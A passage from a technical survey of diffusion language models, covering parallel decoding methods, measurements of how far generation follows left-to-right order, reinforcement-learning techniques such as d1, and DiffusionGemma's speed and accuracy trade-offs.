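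One experiment tested whether a network makes more mistakes in the final answer when it is less certain about the digits leading up to it. In 2,000 arithmetic problems with correct solutions, the final answer and some of the earlier digits were blanked out, and different sets of blanks were compared within the same problem. With the same number of blanks, the network got the answer wrong 17 to 30 percentage points more often when it was most uncertain about the earlier digits than when it was least uncertain.

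For each candidate token, Reliable Parallel Decoding (RPD) adds up the entropy of all earlier positions that will still be blank after the current pass. It accepts the token only if this total is within a budget. The total measures the uncertainty of the text that the token might depend on, whereas the entropy bound of Ben-Hamu and colleagues adds up the uncertainty of the accepted tokens. RPD assumes that a token depends mainly on the text to its left, which suits a worked solution better than a text that can be planned from its ending.

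RPD also checks whether a prediction is stable across layers. It converts the vectors from the later layers into token probabilities, as if each layer were the last. Among Dream's predictions with a final confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, 26.5% were wrong when at least the last two layers had the same top token, but only 4.6% were wrong when at least the last ten did. RPD therefore accepts some moderately confident tokens if enough layers agree and the token's probability has not dropped much by the final layer.

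On four mathematics and programming benchmarks, RPD was at least as accurate as default decoding on LLaDA and Dream, and it ran 2.2 to 6.1 times as fast. The paper claims the highest throughput in every test, but this claim combines results from two versions of the method. The full version was faster than Fast-dLLM in only two of the eight comparisons. A simpler version that fills fixed blocks was usually the fastest, but it was slightly less accurate than default decoding on all four LLaDA benchmarks.

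Attention weights can also indicate dependence. *Cluster-Level Attention-Guided Parallel Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CLAD, which groups neighbouring high-confidence positions into spans and uses the attention weights from the same pass to estimate how strongly the spans depend on each other. If two spans are each other's strongest connection and that connection is stronger than average, CLAD accepts the longer span and delays the other.

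On LLaDA and Dream models, CLAD ran 1.77 to 8.47 times as fast as placing one token per pass, with broadly comparable accuracy in most tests. It treats strong attention as a sign of a possible conflict, but attention weights only show where the network moved information. CLAD checks for conflicts only between spans, so within a span, where words such as "New" and "York" stand side by side, it relies on the confidence threshold alone.

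*PIG* (Fruytier, Xue and colleagues, 2026) estimates the conflicts directly by training a small extra network, with about 2 million parameters, to predict how placing one token would change the uncertainty at every other position. From these predictions, the program estimates how many tokens would have been different if it had placed them one at a time, and it stops adding tokens when that number exceeds a set limit. On LLaDA, this allowed up to 1.7 times as many tokens per pass as Fast-dLLM at the same accuracy. Because the method tries to match the model's own one-at-a-time output, it does not correct mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

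### Repairing conflicts afterwards

A program can also accept conflicting tokens and correct them later, if the model can revise them. But revisions made at the same time can conflict too. Suppose the canvas contains "Los York". If both positions change at once, each to match the other, the result is "New Angeles", and another round could turn it back into "Los York". To prevent this, one word has to stay in place while the other changes. In DiffusionGemma, the entropy bound can do this. If the network gives both words about even odds, the program keeps at most one of them and replaces the other with a random token.

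Pynadath, Perez-Nieves and colleagues (2026), in *RES*, measured how much DiffusionGemma relies on revising accepted tokens. At the default bound of 0.1, 97% to 99% of accepted positions never changed again, so the bound prevented most conflicts without revision. They then loosened the bound to accept more tokens per pass. Average accuracy on two programming benchmarks and a set of graduate-level science questions stayed near 70% when the model could revise accepted tokens, but fell from 73% to about 20% when those tokens were frozen.

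Masked models need further training before they can revise in this way. In *DMax*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) retrain LLaDA-2.0-mini, a smaller member of the LLaDA2.0 family. They blank out most of a training text, have the model fill in all the blanks in one pass, and train it to recover the original text from its own flawed version. When they used random tokens as the errors instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell from the original model's 92.6% to 68.7%. They argue that random tokens look nothing like the mistakes a model really makes. DiffusionGemma did learn to revise from random tokens, so the drop may be due more to this brief retraining than to random noise in general.

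Training on the model's own errors was not enough when many errors appeared together. Accuracy on GSM8K was 68% when the model filled every position in a 32-token block at once and then refined them. DMax therefore also uses soft tokens at the filled positions, which contain more of the blank's vector when the prediction is less certain. This marks doubtful words for the next pass, and it raised accuracy in the same test to 90%.

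RES, which Pynadath and colleagues propose, finalizes some tokens before the whole canvas is ready. Once the run of accepted tokens at the left edge is long enough, RES moves it into the finished text and adds new random tokens on the right. Positions further ahead can still change. Finalizing tokens early saves computation on settled text, but it leaves less time to correct the tokens at the left edge.

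| Method | Model and benchmark | Tokens per pass, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPD | LLaDA-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 1.0 → about 3.6 | 76.5% → 78.9% |
| RPD | LLaDA-8B-Instruct, HumanEval | 1.0 → about 6.3 | 43.3% → 43.9% |
| DMax | LLaDA-2.0-mini, GSM8K | 2.04 → 5.48 | 92.6% → 92.1% |
| DMax | LLaDA-2.0-mini, MATH-500 | 2.58 → 5.94 | 75.8% → 75.4% |
| RES | DiffusionGemma, average of seven benchmarks | 19.3 → 25.5 | 80.7% → 78.8% |

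The gains can't be compared across methods because their baselines differ. RPD's baseline places one token per pass, while RES's already uses the entropy bound. RPD's figures also count the end markers that fill unused space. With RES, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 93.1% to 82.4%, a much larger drop than its average across benchmarks. On the other six benchmarks together, accuracy fell by about half a point.

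### What still takes another pass

All these methods decide which tokens to accept together or how to correct them afterwards, but the tokens within a pass are still drawn independently. If two open choices depend on each other, the program must either settle one and run another pass for the other, or accept both and risk needing a later pass for repairs. A chain of choices, each depending on the one before, takes about as many passes as there are choices. The savings in passes come from text that the existing context already determines, such as the rest of a name or the closing brackets of a formula.

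This is one reason the same method saves more passes on some tasks than on others. RPD needed about 41 passes to fill 256 positions with LLaDA on HumanEval and 99 on MATH-500, although differences in answer length also affect these numbers.

These methods also do not remove errors in the predictions themselves, because confidence, entropy and agreement between layers all come from the same network that makes the predictions. If the network predicts a wrong number confidently and consistently, that number can pass all these tests.

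## Do current models really generate in parallel and out of order?

A diffusion model can generate tokens in any order, but when writing out reasoning, it mostly fills in the leftmost few positions that are still empty. Researchers have measured how strong this tendency is but disagree about its cause.

### Measuring parallelism and order

Zhong and colleagues use one measure for parallelism and another for order. Average Finalization Parallelism (AFP) is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of passes in which at least one token became final:

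AFP = n / (number of passes that finalize a token)

An autoregressive model scores 1, and a model that places all n tokens in a single pass scores n.

Kendall's τ compares the order in which tokens became final with their order on the page. It looks at every pair of tokens. A pair is concordant if the left token became final first and discordant if the right one did. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

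τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Strict left-to-right generation gives 1, and strict right-to-left generation gives −1.

Suppose a model writes the five tokens "The answer is 42 ." in three passes. It places "The" and the full stop first, then "answer" and "is", and finally "42". AFP is 5/3, or about 1.67. Of the ten token pairs, five are concordant, three are discordant because the full stop was placed before the three middle tokens, and two are tied. That gives a τ of 0.2. The second row of the table shows this case.

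| Pass in which each token becomes final | AFP | Concordant | Discordant | Tied | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 1 | 1.67 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1.67 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the third row, no token becomes final before one to its left, yet τ is only 0.8, because tied pairs count in the denominator. A low τ can therefore mean that the model finalized tokens out of order or that it finalized many at once. A variant called τ_b makes the denominator smaller when there are ties, and gives 0.89 for the third row.

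### Order and parallelism by type of task

Zhong and colleagues tested eight masked diffusion models on 58 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, language understanding, coding and tool use. The models were less accurate than autoregressive models of similar size, and those that came close usually generated text in small blocks. The team analyzed AFP and τ only for LLaDA2-flash, the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 model. The main τ figures describe the order within each block, since the model always generates the blocks from left to right.

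Generation was close to left-to-right in mathematics, reasoning and coding, where τ was above 0.8, and less so in language understanding and tool use. Parallelism, measured by AFP, was high in coding and tool use. LLaDA2-flash therefore wrote code nearly from left to right, but several tokens at a time.

Correct answers had a higher AFP than incorrect ones. In mathematics and knowledge questions, AFP also rose from block to block when the answer was correct and stayed flat when it was not. One would expect this from a program that accepts tokens by confidence, because a model's confidence in what comes next rises when it is on the right track.

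The tokens that LLaDA2-flash placed at the same time were mostly line breaks, punctuation, brackets, formatting symbols and stock phrases. In a program, for example, the first line of a loop determines the line break and indentation that follow. The model kept less strictly to left-to-right order at transitions, such as the step from the reasoning to the final answer, and in the last block of a text, where it tended to place the end marker first and then fill the gap before it. On Sudoku puzzles, masked models tended to fill the easier blanks first.

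When the model got stuck repeating itself, AFP rose to five to seven times its normal value and τ fell close to zero. Generating so many tokens at once creates ties, which account for at least part of the drop in τ.

Zhong and colleagues also report that the model generates names, numbers and punctuation first and adds descriptive words later. The evidence is weak because the note to their data defines a token's "step" as its position inside the block. If that definition is right, the averages would show where these words appear in the block, not when the model generated them.

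### DiffusionGemma's looser order

In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded which canvas positions DiffusionGemma's sampling program accepted in each pass. They used 20 prompts for each of six kinds of task and ran each prompt five times. They left out end markers and padding because the program accepts the empty tail of a canvas first. With the tail included, the correlation between a token's position and the order in which it was accepted was about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards.

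| Task | τ_b | Tokens accepted per pass | Pairs accepted in the same pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Code completion (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Code from a description (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON, a format for structured data | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

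For the first five tasks, these figures imply that roughly four-fifths of the pairs accepted in different passes were in reading order. The JSON pairs accepted in different passes split almost evenly between reading order and the reverse, but they made up only 28% of all JSON pairs.

Most of the out-of-order generation is local. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the tokens of the mathematics answers and compared when each group received its first token, τ_b rose steadily from 0.59 for groups of four to 0.91 for groups of 64. DiffusionGemma usually starts the left part of a canvas before the right part, but it doesn't go token by token.

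The study uses the time when each position was first accepted, although the program reversed an acceptance about 7.5 times per text on average. τ_b was similar in texts with no reversals.

### The training-data explanation

Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* that diffusion models drift towards left-to-right order because they learn from sequential text. They measure this with global ARness, the share of tokens placed in the leftmost remaining blank. When the decoding program always took the most confident predictions, ARness was 0.73 for LLaDA and 0.92 for Dream. Fast-dLLM, the threshold method for accepting several tokens per pass, raised it to 0.87 and 0.94. These results suggest that Fast-dLLM gains its speed by filling blanks from left to right more quickly.

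To measure how sequential the training data is, they divided each text into segments s₁ to s_N and had a separate autoregressive model score each segment twice, with and without the segments before it:

SeqDep = average over n ≥ 2 of [ log p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) − log p(sₙ | x) ]

Here x is the prompt. The result would be zero if the segments were independent given the prompt. It was high for both FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and OpenR1-Math, a set of long worked solutions, where it kept rising as the reasoning went on.

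This shows that the parts of a text depend on each other, but not that a model has to write them from left to right. Averaged over many texts, and with accurate probabilities, the gain in predictability equals the mutual information between a segment and the text before it. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the later segment would make the earlier text more predictable by the same amount. The measure also can't show whether a dependence comes from the problem itself or from a convention of writing.

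Their fine-tuning result is more direct evidence that training data can shift the order in which a model generates tokens, at least when the model's ARness is not already close to the maximum. After further training on long worked solutions, LLaDA's ARness rose from 0.73 to 0.81, while Dream's barely moved, from 0.92 to 0.93.

Another possible cause of left-to-right generation is starting from the weights of an autoregressive model, as Dream did and LLaDA did not. Hou and Kwok (2026), in *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models*, note that the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, while its conversion into the block diffusion model Fast-dLLM v2 used only 1 billion. Such a short conversion probably leaves much of the left-to-right behaviour in place.

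Training in blocks also favours left-to-right order. In left-to-right generation, all the text before the next token is visible and none of the text after it is. When a model like LLaDA trains on whole texts with random blanks, on average half of the other positions match that pattern. With blocks of 32 tokens, the average match is 75% for a token in the second block and 95% for one in the tenth, because all the earlier blocks are visible and the later ones are absent.

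These two causes do not fully explain the left-to-right tendency, because LLaDA shows it without either of them. Hou and Kwok compared LLaDA on HumanEval with SDAR, a block model converted from an autoregressive one, using blocks of 32 tokens and placing one token per pass. SDAR placed 75% of its tokens within two positions of where strict left-to-right order would have put them, and LLaDA placed 70%.

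Left-to-right order also works best for block models. On all three that Hou and Kwok tested, always filling the leftmost blank gave the highest average accuracy over six benchmarks, 0.8 to 3.0 points above the next best way of placing one token at a time. They then generated tokens in parallel while keeping this order, by letting the program accept several tokens per pass, but only as an unbroken run of confident predictions starting at the leftmost blank. Average accuracy stayed within 0.6 points, and generation was 1.3 to 3.6 times as fast.

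Results conflict on whether LLaDA is more accurate with left-to-right order or confidence order. Hou and Kwok found left-to-right order the least accurate on HumanEval, 4.2 points behind confidence order. Li and colleagues measured 71.9% for left-to-right order and 51.9% for confidence order.

### Training on several lines of reasoning at once

If models generate in sequential order because their training data is sequential, training them on different data should weaken that order. Li and colleagues tested this with a method called NAP. They fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on about 103,000 examples. For each example, a stronger model wrote several independent solutions to a problem, some of them wrong, and a closing summary drew on all of them to give the correct answer. During generation, the canvas has separate areas for three solutions and one for the summary, and the program must place tokens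 in all three solutions in every pass. Within each solution, it first places the tokens the model is most confident about.

The baseline models trained on the same solutions written out as ordinary long reasoning, and they generated with standard decoding.

| Model and benchmark | One token per pass: baseline → NAP | Four tokens per pass: baseline → NAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dream, GSM8K | 78.0% → 83.6% | 46.5% → 60.9% |
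| Dream, MATH-500 | 47.4% → 49.6% | 16.2% → 23.8% |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 83.5% → 84.1% | 54.1% → 56.1% |
| LLaDA, MATH-500 | 45.0% → 47.0% | 21.4% → 26.6% |

NAP scored higher in every comparison, and in these four its lead was larger at four tokens per pass. It also led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but at three tokens per pass both methods scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

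These gains probably don't come from a less sequential order, because most of the improvement remains without the forced parallel schedule. At four tokens per pass, the NAP-trained Dream scored 57.4% on GSM8K with ordinary confidence-based decoding, keeping 10.9 of the 14.4 points gained over the baseline. At one token per pass, ordinary decoding scored higher than the forced schedule, 85.1% to 83.6%. Forcing the schedule on the original Dream, without NAP training, lowered its accuracy.

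Accuracy also rose with the number of solutions. At the same total length, NAP-trained Dream scored 75.4% with one solution (below the baseline's 78.0%), 78.9% with two and 83.6% with three. Three attempts followed by a summary work somewhat like a vote, and a vote can raise accuracy whatever order the model writes in.

Li and colleagues plot NAP filling three parts of the canvas in parallel, but the schedule is designed to produce that pattern, and they give no ARness figure for NAP. The experiment shows that a model can learn to work on several independent solutions at once, but not that it can write the dependent steps of a single solution out of order. Even with NAP, Dream's score on GSM8K fell 23 points when it generated four tokens per pass instead of one.

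### Habit or real dependence?

Better data could remove the sequential order if models only picked it up from their training data, but not if later steps of reasoning really depend on earlier ones. *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) argues that they do, and calls this the "Parallel-Sequential Contradiction". A step is hard to predict when the earlier steps it depends on are unsettled, so the model's loss is lower if it breaks the work into a series of small, nearly certain predictions. On tasks with strong dependence, this pushes the model back towards writing in sequence.

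Random order is a useful test here. When Li and colleagues had the program fill randomly chosen positions, ARness fell to nearly zero and accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 collapsed. Masked training practises every order equally, so lack of practice is not an obvious explanation. A likelier one is that the program was fixing results before the calculations that should have produced them. (Li and colleagues do put much of LLaDA's drop down to the way it was fine-tuned as a chatbot, and they had to restrict its random order to blocks.)

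Letting models choose the generation order has also helped them solve few problems that they can't solve from left to right. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compared free and left-to-right order by giving models many attempts at each problem. The two orders did about equally well with one attempt, but left-to-right order improved more with further attempts and solved most of the problems that free order solved. However, these were existing models trained on ordinary text, so their training could have limited how well they used free order.

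The two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary text because people usually write premises before conclusions. Word order then matches the order of dependence, so neither τ nor ARness can show which one the model is following. A partial replication of the work of Engels and colleagues on DiffusionGemma included science questions, poems, and a task that required the model to present its reasoning in reverse. The researchers tracked which part of the canvas the program accepted as denoising went on, and compared the layout of the steps with a judge's ranking of their logical order. Acceptance followed the logical direction of the task, with an additional bias towards the left.

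Each explanation seems to account for part of the order. A reversed task gives the model no reason to favor the left, so that bias probably comes from the training text or from the autoregressive weights that DiffusionGemma started with. But a left-to-right habit alone would not make the model follow the logic when the logic runs from right to left. Two other results fit the idea that logic influences the order. DiffusionGemma showed almost no preferred order in JSON, where fields often don't depend on each other, and He, Liu and colleagues found that a masked model became more accurate when it had to fill in the inputs of a calculation before the result.

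Three tasks on one model are weak evidence, and all these measurements record when the program accepted a token, which may be later than when the network computed it. If the division is right, new training data could remove the bias to the left and speed up the generation of text whose parts are independent, but a chain of dependent steps would still be written largely in logical order.

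## How are these models trained to reason?

A diffusion model has to learn language before it can learn to reason. Developers either train a new network on trillions of tokens or take a finished autoregressive model and retrain it to fill in blocks. They then fine-tune the model on worked solutions. Some also add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved reasoning in autoregressive models, but standard methods need the probability of each answer, which a diffusion model can only estimate.

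### Starting from scratch or from a finished model

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. This took 130,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H800s, about as many as an autoregressive model of the same size would need for the same data. They also trained autoregressive models on the same data, and the two kinds scored about equally on six benchmarks for a given amount of computation. Earlier work had suggested that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation to match an autoregressive model's likelihood, the probability it assigns to real text. Nie and colleagues give that estimate less weight because likelihood is only an indirect guide to benchmark scores, and diffusion training improves only a bound on it.

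Its successor iLLaDA used five times as much data. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* compares it with Dream, which started from the autoregressive model Qwen2.5, and with Qwen2.5 itself:

| Model | Training tokens | Base version, average of eight benchmarks | Chatbot version, average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion | 51.1 | 54.5 |
| iLLaDA 8B | 12 trillion | 63.9 | 67.1 |
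| Dream 7B | 18 trillion as Qwen2.5, then 0.6 trillion | 61.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 trillion | 63.3 | 77.1 |

Converting Qwen2.5 into Dream took a twentieth of the tokens that iLLaDA needed, and Dream's base version scored within 2.5 points of iLLaDA. The saving depends on someone else having already trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens.

The chatbot version of Qwen2.5 outscores iLLaDA's by 10 points on average and by almost 19 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. iLLaDA's developers attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the two models' instruction data also differed.

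### From Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma from the released weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, which had already been post-trained. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token, so about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active at a time. The conversion added only a 7.8-million-parameter network for self-conditioning. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, it used less than 10% of Gemma 4's training tokens. DiffusionGemma kept Gemma's long context and ability to read images, and it can still write left to right.

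The first training stage teaches the network to denoise canvases of 256 tokens. While denoising a canvas, it can attend to the prompt and clean copies of the earlier canvases, but not to other corrupted canvases. The model could not denoise text before this stage. It soon learned to give good direct answers, but thinking mode took much longer because its chains of thought often collapsed into stuttering or loops at first. Scores in thinking mode started lower than those for direct answers, then rose faster. Google DeepMind kept this stage fairly short to save computation, so longer training might have improved the model's reasoning.

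After the first stage, the model wrote well only when it took many small steps. At 192 steps per canvas, it placed little more than one token per step. When limited to 48 steps, as the finished model is, it often began a sound argument and then kept repeating the same token. Repeated tokens are easy to predict, so entropy fell and the stopping rule ended the canvas early, with the repetition still in it.

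The second stage combines reinforcement learning with sampler distillation. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another, but in sampler distillation the same model is both teacher and student. It learns to produce text in few denoising steps that is as good as the text it writes with many. The same update also applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

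To write in fewer steps, the model has to place more tokens at once without causing conflicts. One way is to settle on an option earlier. In the example with "New York" and "Los Angeles", giving both "New" and "York" a probability of 98% would reduce conflicts from half of the draws to about 4%. The second stage reduces the entropy of the model's predictions, which fits this explanation. It may also make the output less varied.

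| | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per forward pass | About 5 | Nearly 20 |
| Average score on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench-v6 | Baseline | 10 points higher |
| Length of output | Baseline | Nearly half |
| Effect of allowing more steps | Quality rises up to 192 steps | Little gain beyond 48 |

LiveCodeBench-v6 consists of programming problems. Because rewards and distillation share one update, these figures do not show how much each contributed to the 10-point gain.

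Training also became faster over time. The teacher uses the same kind of stopping rule, so it needed fewer steps as its predictions became more certain, and the student learned from shorter and shorter runs. Generation continued to speed up even after the average reward levelled off.

The shorter output is unusual, since reinforcement learning often makes the reasoning of autoregressive models longer. Shorter output multiplies the speed gain, but Google DeepMind also lists it as a limitation because the model doesn't get the improvements that longer reasoning usually brings.

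### Why reinforcement learning needs a probability

Many methods for diffusion models adapt Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm developed for autoregressive models. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

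Generating answers is slow, so the training program updates the network several times with each batch. After the first update, the network is no longer the one that wrote the answers. The program corrects for this with the ratio ρ, which is a token's probability under the updated network divided by its probability under the network that wrote it. For a token with advantage A, the program maximises

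min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising the token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further benefit. Clipping prevents one batch from changing the network too much. A separate penalty keeps the network close to the original model.

An autoregressive model can compute the exact probabilities for ρ in one pass over the finished answer. A diffusion model can reach the same answer by many paths. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the exact probability is a sum over all these paths, which is too large to compute. Even if the model fills only one blank per pass, it can fill eight blanks in 40,320 different orders. Many orders share the same partly filled answers, but a 256-token answer still has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns of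 blanks.

Researchers can instead use a lower bound on the answer's log probability, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). This is the negative of the masked training loss, so the program can estimate it by blanking out random parts of the answer and measuring how well the network predicts them. However, the true value can be well above the bound. The bound is also based on filling in the answer in random order, whereas the sampling program usually places the most confident predictions first and works block by block. Training therefore adjusts a somewhat different process from the one that wrote the answers.

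### How d1 estimates it

In *d1*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reinforcement learning on a masked diffusion language model, which they believe was a first. They first fine-tuned LLaDA on s1K, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with detailed solutions that include checking and backtracking. They then trained the model with diffu-GRPO, their version of GRPO.

LLaDA's own method of estimating likelihood averages over 128 random maskings, which is too slow and uses too much memory for repeated updates. The d1 method uses a single pass. It blanks out the entire answer and a random part of the prompt, then reads off the probability that the network gives to each token of the original answer:

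log p(o | q) ≈ Σₖ log p(oₖ | q′, all answer positions blank)

Here o is the answer, q is the prompt, and q′ is the partly blanked prompt. The program calculates each token's ratio ρ from two such estimates, one from the updated network and one from the older one.

This estimate ignores how the answer's tokens depend on each other, as *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely answers, "New Angeles" gets the same estimated probability as "New York". The method can still work because the update uses only the ratio of two estimates, so some of the error may cancel.

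Blanking out parts of the prompt gives the network a slightly different version of the problem at each update. This reduced overfitting and allowed 12 or even 24 updates per batch instead of the usual two. Blanking out 10% or 30% of the prompt worked best, while at 70% the reward fell sharply late in training.

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four tasks: GSM8K, MATH-500, 4×4 Sudoku and Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number from three given numbers. The table shows accuracy with answers of up to 256 tokens, the length they used for reinforcement learning.

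| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA | 76.7% | 32.4% | 19.5% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.8% | 32.6% | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| diffu-GRPO only | 79.8% | 37.2% | 31.3% | 12.9% |
| Both (d1) | 81.1% | 38.6% | 32.0% | 16.7% |

At all three answer lengths tested, diffu-GRPO alone beat fine-tuning alone on every task. But the evaluation favours it somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues report the best of many checkpoints for the models trained with reinforcement learning and the last checkpoint for the others. Their largest reported gain, 26.2 points on Countdown, is also measured at 512 tokens, where the original LLaDA does worst. With each model at its best length, the gain is 21.5 points. On programming tasks, diffu-GRPO improved most results but lowered LLaDA's HumanEval score by three points at 512 tokens.

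Reinforcement learning did not noticeably lengthen the chains of thought. Training on longer answers is not feasible because LLaDA generates text too slowly. The experiments show that the method can improve short solutions, but not that it can teach a diffusion model to reason over thousands of tokens.

### Newer methods

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the lower bound block by block. The chain rule is exact between blocks, so only the probabilities within each block need approximating. The method places a corrupted and a clean copy of the answer side by side in the input and restricts attention so that each block draws only on the text before it. One pass then covers all blocks at a given level of corruption. This made reinforcement learning practical for models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. In its more careful setting, the larger model scored 1.1 points higher on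 average than its LLaDA2.0 predecessor. But LLaDA2.1 also learned to edit tokens it had already placed, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of reinforcement learning.

Another approach avoids estimating the answer's probability. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, blank out random parts of an answer and calculate how probable the older network finds the missing tokens. They then set a target for the new network:

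log p_target = log p_old + ψA − log Z

A is the answer's advantage, ψ sets the strength of the update, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The full method also mixes in the original model's predictions to limit drift. Suppose the older network gives four missing tokens a combined probability of 0.09. With ψ = 1, the target before dividing by Z is about 0.19 for an advantage of 0.75 and about 0.07 for an advantage of −0.25. The new network learns to match these targets without using a ratio between two estimated answer probabilities.

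Computing Z directly would require a sum over every possible answer. Tang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position, which removes Z from the comparison. Compared with the best earlier methods that use the lower bound, their method raised accuracy by 0.6% to 5% on LLaDA and by up to 19.6% on planning tasks with Dream. Previous research had already found that lower-bound methods work better than d1's estimate.

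Training can also reward individual denoising steps. The network gives the probability of each token placed in a step, so training can use these probabilities without knowing the probability of the final text. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) evaluates a step by filling in the rest of the answer at once from the intermediate canvas. Tang and colleagues note that methods that follow the whole denoising path are unbiased in principle but need much more computation per update.

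Researchers have not settled on one method. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists six other successors to d1, most of which change either the policy update or how the program estimates probabilities. The main text of the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes its combined objective only in words and does not explain how Google DeepMind dealt with this problem.

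### Thinking mode in blocks

DiffusionGemma writes its chain of thought on the same canvases as the rest of its output. It ends the reasoning with a closing tag and then writes its reply. Across seven benchmarks, its output averages about 4,000 tokens (16 canvases) with thinking mode on and about 830 tokens (four canvases) with it off.

The model can spend more computation on a hard problem by using more canvases or more passes per canvas. On AIME 2026 competition math problems, it generated about 6,400 tokens in 391 passes on average, compared with about 880 tokens in 43 passes on GSM8K.

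The model can't change a finished canvas, so it can correct a mistake there only by writing the correction later in the text. A single canvas can also contain the last reasoning steps, the closing tag and the start of the reply, which the model then refines together. On GSM8K, where the average output fills only four canvases, this joint refinement could affect a large share of the text.

Even after training, the model sometimes leaves out the closing tag when the prompt includes images, although its reasoning is correct. As a result, the model scored lower on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, with thinking mode on (54.3%) than with it off (66.0%). Google DeepMind found the problem too late to fix it before release.

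### What is known about Mercury

Inception has disclosed much less about its Mercury models. It states that Mercury 3 accepts up to a million tokens of context, but the announcement gives the model's size only relative to the first Mercury. The announcement does not describe the training data or indicate whether Inception started from an autoregressive model or used reinforcement learning.

Google DeepMind lists the size of Mercury 2 as unknown in its comparison. Users can adjust how much Mercury 2 reasons. In DeepMind's tests, its output averaged about 3,900 tokens at high effort and 1,200 at medium effort. Aditya Grover, who co-wrote *d1*, also co-wrote Inception's 2025 paper on Mercury, but this does not show that Mercury uses the d1 method.

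The missing details also make it hard to assess Inception's claim that diffusion models improve with size as autoregressive models did. By the company's own measure, benchmark performance tripled between the smallest version of the first Mercury and Mercury 3. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that improvement came from size without knowing how the data and training changed.

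## How much faster are they, and what does the speed cost in quality?

DiffusionGemma writes nearly 1,500 tokens per second for one user on one Nvidia H100 processor, about five times as many as Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it started from. But it scores lower than Gemma 4 on all 20 benchmarks in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, by about nine points on average. Its speed advantage also shrinks when many people share the processor, and when the two models are compared at similar accuracy.

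### Why a pass over 256 positions is cheap

In every forward pass, the processor must move the network's parameters from memory into its computing units. Gemma 4 uses about 3.8 billion parameters per token, which is 3.8 gigabytes at eight bits each. An H100 reads roughly 3 terabytes per second, so reading them takes at least 1.3 milliseconds. The calculations, about two operations per parameter, would take about 0.004 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate of some 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second. The computing units are therefore idle most of the time. Engineers call work memory-bound when reading the data takes longer than the calculations, and compute-bound when the calculations take longer.

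A pass over many positions reads each parameter once and uses it for every position. By the same rough figures, if every position used the same parameters, calculation would take less time than reading until a pass covered about 300 positions. In Google DeepMind's measurements, a DiffusionGemma pass over 256 positions takes only 3.2 times as much processor time as a Gemma 4 pass over one.

What matters for speed is how many finished tokens each pass yields. A canvas takes about 12 denoising passes plus one to store the result, and 256 tokens in 13 passes is 19.7 tokens per forward pass. The measured average over seven benchmarks is 19.74. With an average of 13.56 milliseconds per pass, the speed is

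tokens per second = tokens per forward pass / seconds per pass = 19.74 / 0.01356 ≈ 1,456

Gemma 4 writes 204 tokens per second in the same setup without further acceleration, so DiffusionGemma is 7.1 times as fast.

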